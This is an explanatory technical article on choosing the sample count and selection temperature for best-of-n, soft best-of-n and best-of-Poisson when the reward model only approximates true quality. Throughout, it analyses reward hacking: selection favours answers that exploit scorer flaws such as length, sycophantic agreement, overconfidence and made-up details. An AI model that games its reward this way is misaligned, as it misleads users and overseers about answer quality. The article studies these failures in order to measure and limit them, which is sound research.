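# Choosing the number of samples and the selection temperature when the reward model is imperfect

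## What is being chosen when a model picks among its own answers?

Best-of-n sampling gets better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second program scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. This can help because a language model's output is partly random, so twenty runs on one question give twenty different answers, some better than others. The method needs no access to the model's parameters, so people who rent a model through an interface can use it. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to use its customers' feedback to improve an in-car assistant built by someone else.

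The score is the weak point because it only approximates what people want from an answer. The larger n is, the more the result depends on the score being right, and past some point, drawing more answers can make the chosen one worse. So someone has to choose n, usually without being able to measure the quality they care about.

### Two models and two rewards

The reference model is the unmodified language model that generates the candidate answers. The program that scores them is usually a reward model, another language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. It learns from comparisons between answers, because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

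Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. To a question about who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the position might have changed since its last update. The annotator preferred the second. Training adjusts the reward model to fit many such choices, normally under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

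P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. A gap of zero means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

That formula depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change how well the model fits the data. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing it with the score of an answer to another prompt is risky.

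Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the computable score the proxy reward and the quality actually wanted, such as correctness or helpfulness, the true, or gold, reward. The two differ because good human labels are scarce and goals like safety are hard to turn into a number. Experiments therefore need a computable stand-in for the true reward. Schweisthal and colleagues check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Khalaf and colleagues, in their main experiment, instead treat AlpacaRM, an established reward model trained on human preferences, as the truth, and train much smaller reward models to imitate its choices. This makes it easy to assign a "true" reward to 12,600 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, but it doesn't show how well AlpacaRM matches people's preferences.

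### The procedure and its uses

Best-of-n has three steps:

1. Draw n answers independently from the reference model.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy reward.

With n = 1, best-of-n is the same as sampling from the reference model. Softer variants include soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. Soft best-of-n picks an answer at random, favouring high scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Best-of-Poisson makes n random.

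Developers have used the procedure on single questions and on long software tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, using the computing equivalent of 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model to choose among them. Anthropic's deployed product at the time did not include this. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes a coding agent that makes five attempts at a task and a trained critic that picks one. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five.

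Customers can now buy parallel computation. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) describes a Google product that explores several hypotheses at once, and in April 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses parallel computation. Parallel attempts do not necessarily mean best-of-n. For instance, a majority vote over the final answers requires no reward model.

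With agents, selection can also happen during a task. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studies a set-up in which a separate, off-the-shelf language model chooses among candidate actions at every turn, without simulating where each action would lead. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) finds that finer-grained scores, repeated scoring and separate criteria improve the scorer, and that this directly improves best-of-n on long tasks.

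The same routine also produces training data, as *FUSE* (2026) points out. In one experiment in *C2* (2026), a reward model picks the best of 8 answers to each prompt, and another model is fine-tuned on those answers. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) reports that about a million training examples for a model for physical-world agents came from drawing 4 candidates per query and filtering them, in part by checking the final answer. An error in the score then ends up in the new model's weights and can affect many later answers.

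*RewardBench 2* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' scores on a benchmark and the results of best-of-n selection on downstream tasks. This is good evidence for picking the reward model with care, but it doesn't show how many answers one can safely select among with a given reward model.

### Percentiles instead of scores

Raw scores have no natural scale, so the analysis of best-of-n replaces them with ranks. An answer's proxy percentile u is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score below it, so an answer with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of them.

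Suppose first that no two answers tie. Then 30% of the reference model's answers lie below percentile 0.3, 90% lie below 0.9, and so on, which is just to say that percentiles are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. This holds for any reward model and any prompt. It also makes the effect of selection easy to work out. The best of n answers lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile,

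n·u^(n−1),

and its mean is n/(n+1). For n = 4 the winner sits on average at percentile 0.8.

The mean is also the probability that the winner outscores one fresh answer from the reference model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains this by counting. Of n + 1 answers drawn the same way, n belong to best-of-n and one to the reference model, so best-of-n holds the top answer n times out of n + 1. This win rate is based on the proxy's scores, and people might judge the answers differently.

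To bring in the true reward, let m(u) be the average true reward of answers at proxy percentile u. Call this the percentile profile. The selection rule uses nothing but the proxy, so an answer chosen at percentile u is worth m(u) on average whether it came out of a pool of 4 or 400. The expected true reward of the selected answer is therefore

f(n) = ∫₀¹ m(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

Only the weights depend on n, and they concentrate near u = 1 as n grows. They are the same for every prompt, so one can average the profiles of many prompts and then apply the formula once.

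If m(u) = u, then f(n) = n/(n+1) and more answers always help. If m is flat, the reward model carries no information about true quality and selection doesn't help. An invented profile such as m(u) = u − ½u²⁰ is more troublesome. True reward rises almost as fast as the proxy for most of the range, reaches 0.84 near the 89th percentile, and then drops to 0.5 at the very top. The integral gives f(n) = n/(n+1) − ½·n/(n+20), which is 0.72 at n = 4, 0.75 at n = 8 and 0.60 at n = 64.

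### How far selection moves the model

Researchers usually plot true reward against the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) as well as against n. The KL divergence measures how far selection moves the distribution of answers from that of the reference model. It is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability after selection to its probability under the reference model. It is zero if selection changes nothing. People want to keep it small because a small value suggests that the reference model's other abilities have survived.

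For best-of-n without ties the ratio is simply n·u^(n−1). Its logarithm is ln n + (n−1)·ln u, and the average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n = ln n − 1 + 1/n.

The last column of the table belongs to the invented profile above; the others hold for any reward model without ties.

| n | Mean proxy percentile | KL divergence | True reward, invented profile |
|---|---|---|---|
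| 1 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 0.60 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 4.55 | 0.53 |

Best-of-n moves away from the reference model slowly. Each fourfold increase in n adds at most ln 4, or about 1.39, to the KL divergence, so reaching a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 answers. Even so, true reward in the example peaks at a divergence of only about 1.2.

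The formula can overstate the KL divergence when the same answer can come up more than once. Many papers had treated it as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is in general only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the good one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The gap is small when repeats among the n answers are unlikely, as with long free-form text. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", the bound was already loose at about 20 answers. With ties, the win rate n/(n+1) is also only an upper bound.

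In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show that no other way of reweighting a model's answers has a win rate even one percentage point higher than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. They assume that no two answers tie, which they consider a mild simplification because a language model can write so many different answers. The win rate is measured by the same reward that selects the answers, so with an imperfect proxy the result only guarantees that best-of-n is efficient at getting high proxy scores. They are also wary of using KL divergence to measure unwanted change, because answer length in their experiments varied a great deal in ways that the estimated KL did not reflect.

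### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking for any selection method with a single parameter θ, such as n, provided that raising θ raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence. Reward hacking, also called over-optimisation, occurs when there is a setting θ† such that every higher setting yields a lower expected true reward, even though the proxy reward keeps rising. They call the largest such θ† the "hacking threshold".

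That last step looks like a mistake. Once true reward is falling steadily, every later setting also has only worse settings above it, so the largest θ† would be at the far end of the scale. The smallest θ† is the peak of f, which the paper solves for and describes as the ideal operating parameter. So the hacking threshold is best read as the setting beyond which true reward falls although proxy reward still rises, which is n = 8 for the invented profile.

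Real reward models show the same pattern. For three reference models, Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions. They then selected among the answers with an existing reward model. The average score of the selected answer kept rising with n, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The accuracy peak was not visible in the curve of scores.

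Choosing n is hard because estimating the profile m(u) requires true rewards, which means human judgement or an expensive substitute for it. The weights n·u^(n−1) are known in advance, and the percentiles need only some extra sampling and scoring. Khalaf and colleagues assume that the true reward and the reward model's score are both available for every answer in a calibration set, a sample collected once to choose the setting. Schweisthal and colleagues assume one true reward per prompt, taken from a log of past answers, but many users will have no true rewards.

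Even a fairly large set of labelled answers can contain few from the range where most selected answers fall. At n = 256, half of all selected answers lie above the 99.7th percentile. If 1,000 answers were drawn at random from the reference model and labelled with their true reward, only about three would lie above that point.

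## Why does true quality fall while the score keeps rising?

Khalaf and colleagues attribute the rise and fall of true reward to the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's worth, so the winner tends to overpay. The top-scoring of n answers tends to be overrated for the same reason. But an overrated answer can still be the best one available, and choosing among more answers can keep improving the result even as the winners become more overrated. True reward falls only if the answers with the very highest scores are worse, on average, than answers with somewhat lower scores.

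### Overrated winners

Suppose that an answer's true reward V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model adds an independent error X with the same distribution, so the score is V + X and has variance 2. Half of the variation in scores comes from quality and half from error, so on average half of any high score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general formula, which for means of zero is

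E[V | score = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The best of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. Scores here have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's mean score is about 2.50, twice its mean true reward of about 1.25.

| n | Winner's mean score | Winner's mean true reward | Mean true reward if the error has variance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
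| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.03 |

The disappointment grows with n, but true reward also grows without peaking, even in the last column, where the error has nine times the variance of true quality. A noisier reward model makes selection less useful but not harmful.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) has an equivalent formula for programs that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the change that measures best. It links this formula to the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will show up in the offspring. Management researchers call the same effect "post-decision surprise" or "the optimizer's curse", according to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), and statisticians would call it regression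 to the mean.

### What a peak requires

The percentile profile m(u), the average true reward of answers at proxy percentile u, shows why f(n) has no peak in the normal case. There m rises throughout, reaching 0.91 at the 90th percentile and 1.64 at the 99th. Drawing one more answer either keeps the current winner or replaces it with one at a higher percentile. If m never decreases, that replacement can't lower the expected true reward. So f(n) can fall only if m falls somewhere, and for f(n) to fall at large n, m must fall near the top percentiles, where nearly all the winners are.

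Gao and colleagues reason similarly that independent normal error can't be the only problem. If it were, true reward would always rise with the proxy, but in their experiments it fell.

Some authors also use "winner's curse" for this second problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a straight-line model predicts an outcome from a treatment that ranges from 0 to 1. The model's average error on past data can be arbitrarily small. It recommends a treatment of 1 and predicts a good outcome there, but the actual outcome is zero. Testing the model on held-out past data doesn't reveal the problem, because hardly any of those data lie where the model fails. A reward model that does well on typical answers can fail in the same way on the answers selected when n is large.

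### Features that earn score without quality

True quality can fall while the score rises when a feature correlates with quality in the reward model's training data but not elsewhere. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better, and selection then favours length beyond the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

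*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists other features that raise the score, including overconfidence, agreement with the user, the position of an answer, redundant whitespace and made-up supporting details. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds several such biases in state-of-the-art reward models, including a preference for the phrasing of particular language models, and reduces only some of them. Agreement is a particularly plausible reason for true quality to fall as n grows. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) takes questions with known answers, adds a user's mistaken guess to the prompt, and compares the scores of an answer that agrees with the guess and one that corrects it. Its theory predicts that a larger n will produce more sycophantic answers where agreement scores higher.

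The answers that cause the decline can be very rare. Schweisthal and colleagues constructed an example with 24 possible answers. Sixteen ordinary ones make up 96% of the model's output and succeed 55% to 85% of the time. The other eight make up 4% and succeed 5% to 25% of the time. The score equals the success rate, except that the eight bad answers get a bonus of 0.65. Only two of them outscore the best ordinary answer, and those two account for 1% of the output. With n = 8, about 92% of sample pools contain neither, and selection raises the success rate from 68% to 75%. With n = 256, about 92% of pools contain at least one, and the success rate drops to 29%.

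Bad answers don't even need a bonus if their scores vary more. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) assumes that correct and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out, a small pool favours the correct answers and a large pool favours the wrong ones. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

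n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

This is an approximate crossing point rather than the best n, and it is extremely sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. With a gap of 1 between the means, a difference of 0.4 gives n* ≈ 23, while a difference of 0.3 gives about 259. Even in this simple model, then, guessing the peak from rough knowledge of a reward model seems hopeless.

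### Errors with heavier tails than quality

A profile can also fall when error is independent of quality, provided that extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens to answers whose score V + X exceeds a threshold t. They need these conditions:

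- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, meaning that for large x the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed x as one error alone. A huge total then almost always comes from a single huge error.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to zero as t grows.

Then

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

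Almost every answer with an extremely high score got it through a very large error, so these answers are on average only as good as ones picked at random. This theorem about thresholds also applies to best-of-n, because the expected true reward f(n) is a weighted average of the above-threshold means, and the weight shifts to higher thresholds as n grows. In this setting, mild selection helps and extreme selection gains nothing, so f(n) must rise and then fall.

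By contrast, Kwa and colleagues show that the average true reward above the threshold grows without bound if true reward has no upper limit and the error has a lighter tail, one that shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) tests how visible the difference is at realistic sizes, using simulations with n up to 512. Normal error never produced a downturn. Laplace error, whose tail is exactly exponential, produced a plateau. Student-t error is heavy-tailed, more so with fewer degrees of freedom. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true reward rose and then fell at every level of correlation tested. With 30, it was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. So a curve that rises throughout an experiment may still peak at a larger n.

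Heavy tails can do more damage in training than in best-of-n. Kwa and colleagues show that a heavy-tailed score allows models with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, since a tiny chance of a gigantic score is enough to raise the average. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids this extreme for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, because the expected score can grow no faster than a power of log n. This limit on the score doesn't stop true reward from sinking back to the average.

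Kwa and colleagues found that the scores Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, and so light-tailed. The scores for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous, but people don't select among random strings in practice. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed error but don't prove it, and they tested only two fairly small reward models. Still, the result makes heavy-tailed error an unlikely explanation for most of the falling curves that people have measured. They guess that quality falls because error and quality depend on each other.

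They illustrate this with an example in which V is standard normal. Answers with V between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all other answers get no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet most high-scoring answers are mediocre ones with a large positive error, so the average true reward falls from about 0.91 at a score of 1.7 to 0.29 at a score of 4. At still higher scores the average eventually rises back towards 1, because the better of these mediocre answers need less error to reach a given score. Kwa and colleagues state that it tends to 0, which seems to be a slip. The example still supports their argument, since about 2% of answers score above 4 and a pool of 50 will usually contain one.

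When best-of-n does worse on average than the reference model, the reward model's error must depend on answer quality. If the error were independent of quality, a better answer would always be at least as likely to reach a given score as a worse one. Selecting by score then couldn't do worse on average than picking an answer at random from the reference model, however heavy the error's tails.

### The first scaling law

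Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of the fall in true quality. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with the proxies and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

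For best-of-n, the gold reward R, measured from the reference model's average, closely followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Since KL = ln n − 1 + 1/n, the corresponding number of samples is approximately

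n ≈ exp(1 + (α/(2β))²).

If α/(2β) is 2, for example, the peak is at n ≈ 147. If it is 2.2, the peak is at about 343, so a 10% error in the ratio more than doubles n. But the curve is flat near the peak, so missing the best d by 10% loses only 1% of the possible gain. With a peak at 147, overshooting loses a quarter of the gain only at about 22,000 samples. Under this law, an estimate of n that is off by a factor of two does little harm.

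Gao and colleagues chose the law's form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Both constants varied smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies overoptimised less. In their interpretation, ordinary overrating lowers the initial slope α, while β mostly reflects the reward model's failures on answers unlike its training data. This is consistent with the distinction between overrating and a falling profile, although a good fit to the data can't establish the cause by itself.

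The gold score on a single prompt can change much less regularly than the average over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winning answer at n = 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was a tornado, at −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was a pothole, at 0.55. The proxy score rose throughout. The gold scores stand in for true quality, but they come from a larger reward model, which here rated the pothole above the expected answer, a sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the gap between their gold labels and what people want.

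Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number M of comparisons in the training data from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy they found the best n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. The gain at the peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), which fitted far better than M or √M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. More preference data raises the peak, but each further increase requires multiplying the amount of data.

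In this theory, the strength of selection, measured by KL divergence, should grow like log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, the divergence is close to log n, so the number of samples n should grow roughly in proportion to M. The theory doesn't determine the constant, so it can't give a specific n for a given reward model.

### Accuracy on school mathematics

Mathematics problems don't require a gold model, because we can check the final answer. In the GSM8K experiment of Schweisthal and colleagues, accuracy peaked and then fell while the score kept rising. That experiment used an older scorer, the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST-RM-2.1. They also ran the 1.7-billion-parameter version of a newer scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from one answer to the best of 256.

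| Reference model | Older scorer | Newer scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +23.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | +15.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | +3.11 |

Only two of the three curves for the older scorer rise before they fall. Gemma gained at least 4.84 points at a smaller n and lost little by going on to n = 256. Llama gained at least a third of a point, then lost it again. Qwen, the strongest of the three models, did best at n = 1 among the tested values, so any selection with this scorer made its results worse.

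Both Llama and Qwen ended up less accurate than with a single answer, which independent error can't explain. Llama's half-point loss may well be chance, since the result at n = 256 depends on a few top-scoring answers to each problem. Qwen's loss is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that when the model is good, the answers the old scorer rates highest are wrong more often than the model's ordinary ones.

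Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a much steeper fall on the same benchmark, also with Llama-3.2-3B and an OASST scorer. Accuracy dropped from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at n = 512. It also dropped from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, which has varied reasoning tasks. These losses are far larger than Gao's law implies for a few hundred samples with a peak in the usual range, so the flat curve it predicts may not hold for other reward models and tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to atypical answers whose surface features earn high scores.

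A newer scorer does not always solve the problem. Yu and colleagues also tried two smaller versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. Both showed the same rise and fall on GSM8K and did worse than the old OASST model.

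## Is it better to draw fewer answers or to choose among them less strictly?

A user who suspects that selection is over-optimizing the reward model can draw fewer answers, or can keep drawing many but not always pick the top-scoring one. Drawing fewer is usually better because it takes less compute and tends to lose little or no true reward. The comparison involves three controls: the number of answers n in best-of-n, the strictness λ in soft best-of-n, and the average number of extra answers μ in best-of-Poisson.

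### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n starts like best-of-n, by drawing n answers and scoring them. It then picks answer i at random with probability

P(i) = e^(λ·r_i) / (e^(λ·r_1) + … + e^(λ·r_n)),

where r_i is the proxy reward of answer i. Suppose that four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4. With λ = 1, their chances are 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. With λ = 0, each has a 25% chance, and a random pick from n random answers is the same as a single answer from the reference model. As λ grows, the chance of the top answer approaches 100%, which is best-of-n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, note that λ can also be negative. The rule then favours low scores and in the limit returns the worst of the n answers.

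The selection temperature is 1/λ, so a higher temperature means less strict selection. Aminian and colleagues call the multiplier λ the temperature, so in their paper a higher temperature means stricter selection.

Adding independent random noise to every score and returning the answer with the highest noisy score gives exactly the same probabilities, provided the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale 1/λ. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) uses this equivalence, called the Gumbel-max trick, to analyse a private version of best-of-n. The equivalence also shows that softening does little to repair a reward model. Softening amounts to deliberately using a noisier scorer, and it helps only because stricter selection with the original scorer would do harm.

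With two answers and λ = 1, the formula for P(i) is the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models. The rule then picks each answer as often as the reward model predicts a person would prefer it. This is no reason to think λ = 1 is the best setting, especially with larger pools.

### The distribution that soft best-of-n approximates

Soft best-of-n is closely related to a standard problem in training language models: get a high average proxy reward without moving far from the reference model. If π is the new distribution of answers and π_ref that of the reference model, the quantity to maximise is

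E_π[r] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

A large λ makes the penalty small. The solution is the exponentially tilted distribution

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(λ·r(y)) / Z,

in which Z is the average of e^(λ·r) over the reference model's answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the solution, substitute the definition of π_λ into its KL divergence from π and rearrange. The objective becomes

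(1/λ) · ln Z − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π equals π_λ, so no other distribution reaches the same average proxy reward with a smaller KL divergence.

Sampling directly from π_λ is normally infeasible. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computing the right probability for the next token requires summing over every possible continuation of the answer. One exception is an experiment in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026), where the model answers multiple-choice questions with a single letter from A to E, so the sum has five terms.

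For ordinary text, soft best-of-n replaces Z with the average of e^(λ·r) over the n answers in the pool. That average converges to Z as n grows, so soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution π_λ. Drawing more answers always makes selection stricter in best-of-n, but in soft best-of-n with λ fixed, this effect eventually stops and the KL divergence levels off at that of π_λ. After that, extra answers only improve the approximation to π_λ.

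### Selection temperature and token temperature

The selection temperature is used only after the answers are finished. It is different from the temperature setting in most language model interfaces, which controls how the model picks each token as it writes. A low token temperature favours likely tokens, and a high one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance.

Wang and colleagues put the two kinds of adjustment into one formula, with probabilities proportional to

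p(y)^α · e^(β·r(y)),

where p is the reference model and β plays the part of λ. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary tilted distribution, while a larger α favours answers that the model itself considers likely. For one-letter answers, α is simply 1 divided by the token temperature. The correspondence is not exact for longer answers, because token temperature rescales the probabilities at every step, whereas α acts on the probability of the whole answer.

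Their experiment shows that α can affect accuracy even without a reward model. With β = 0, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 63.4% of the science questions correctly when it sampled normally and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer.

To use the combined formula on longer text, Wang and colleagues draw candidates from the unmodified model p and give each a weight of exp((α − 1)·ln p(y) + β·r(y)). The coefficient of ln p(y) is α − 1 rather than α because sampling from p already contributes one factor of p(y).

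Changing the token temperature changes the reference model, and therefore each answer's percentile and the profile m(u). A value of n or λ chosen at one token temperature may therefore be wrong at another. At a token temperature of zero, the n answers are normally identical, so selecting among them has no effect.

### Why λ does not carry over to another reward model

Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the probabilities in soft best-of-n, but adding a constant doesn't, because it cancels. If a second reward model gives scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 to the four answers above, the ranking is the same, but soft best-of-n with λ = 1 now picks the top answer 99.995% of the time. If a third reward model scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the top answer's chance is only 29%. Best-of-n would make the same choice with all three reward models.

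How much this matters is easy to calculate if the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Tilting then raises the average score by λs² and leaves the spread alone, and the KL divergence is

KL = (λs)² / 2.

With λ = 1, the divergence is 0.5 for a reward model with s = 1 and 4.5 for one with s = 3. Soft best-of-n would not reach 4.5 in a finite pool, since that is about the divergence of best-of-256. With s = 3, it would in practice behave much like best-of-n.

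The same thing can happen with one reward model and different prompts. If the scores are close together on one prompt and far apart on another, the same λ gives mild selection on the first and strict selection on the second. Khalaf and colleagues avoided this in one experiment by drawing all 60,000 answers from a single prompt. Pooling answers from several prompts before tilting creates another problem, because the tilt then also favours prompts whose answers tend to score high. According to *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026), a pooled tilt matches separate tilts only if the normalising constant Z is the same for every prompt.

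One remedy is to replace each score with its proxy percentile u and weight answers by e^(λu). A given λ then produces the same strength of selection for every reward model and prompt, as long as there are no ties. Khalaf and colleagues use percentiles when they tune λ, although their description of soft best-of-n uses raw scores. A λ tuned on percentiles can produce quite a different strength of selection when applied to raw scores. On percentiles, λ = 1 puts the selected answer at the 58th percentile on average. On normally distributed raw scores, it puts the answer at the 76th percentile when the standard deviation s is 1 and at the 98th when s is 3.

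Converting scores to percentiles discards the size of the gaps between them. If two answers are both near the top of the reference model's range, their percentiles are close even when one scores far higher than the other. This matters only if large gaps in score reflect large gaps in quality, which is doubtful for the extreme scores that cause over-optimisation.

### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which needs only one parameter, μ. It draws a random number N from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates N + 1 answers, and returns the one with the highest score. Adding one guarantees at least one answer and makes the average number of answers μ + 1.

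The distribution of the winner's percentile takes a few lines to derive:

1. The guaranteed answer lies below percentile u with probability u, and N further answers all do so with probability u^N.
2. A Poisson variable equals k with probability e^(−μ)·μ^k/k!, so the average of u^N is e^(−μ) · Σ (μu)^k/k! = e^(−μ(1−u)).
3. Multiplying the two gives the distribution function F(u) = u·e^(−μ(1−u)).
4. Differentiating gives the density (1 + μu)·e^(−μ(1−u)).
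5. The mean is 1 minus the area under F, which comes to 1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ².

At μ = 5, the winner's mean percentile is about 0.840.

Tilting the percentiles gives a density proportional to e^(λu). The best-of-Poisson density contains a similar factor, e^(μu), multiplied by 1 + μu, which changes much more slowly near the top. So best-of-Poisson comes close to the solution of the KL-penalised problem without computing Z. In their conference slides, Khalaf and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, where each new penalty strength requires another training run.

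In the first version of the paper, they report that at equal mean percentile its KL divergence exceeds that of the tilted distribution by at most 0.007. This bound is loose, since evaluating their formula gives a maximum gap of about 0.0007, at μ between 3 and 4.

A small change to the method removes the gap altogether. Instead of adding one to the Poisson number, draw the number again whenever it comes out as zero. If λ is the mean of the Poisson distribution before this correction, the winner's distribution function is

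(e^(λu) − 1) / (e^λ − 1),

which is exactly that of the tilted distribution on percentiles. The price is a slightly larger number of answers on average.

### The controls at equal mean percentile

The table compares the rules at the same mean proxy percentile, 0.840. Redrawing zeros produces the tilted distribution. No whole number n gives best-of-n this mean, so its figures use the formulas with a fractional n. True reward follows the invented profile m(u) = u − ½u²⁰ from the first section.

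| Rule | Average number of answers | KL divergence | Winners above the 99th percentile | True reward, invented profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, n ≈ 5.24 | 5.24 | 0.8471 | 5.1% | 0.736 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 5 | 6.00 | 0.8334 | 5.8% | 0.727 |
| Tilted distribution, λ ≈ 6.16 | 6.17 | 0.8329 | 6.0% | 0.725 |

Best-of-Poisson is within about 0.0005 of the optimal KL divergence, and best-of-n is about 0.014 above it. At the same KL divergence, best-of-n's mean percentile would be only about a quarter of a percentage point lower than the tilted distribution's, which agrees with Gui and colleagues' finding that no rule beats best-of-n by as much as one point.

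Best-of-Poisson needs about 15% more answers to achieve this. The mean percentile of the best of n answers, n/(n+1), rises more slowly as n grows, so prompts that get many answers gain less than prompts that get few answers lose. The random number of answers also makes computing time harder to plan. At μ = 5, about 7% of prompts get ten or more answers, and one in 150 gets a single answer, with no selection.

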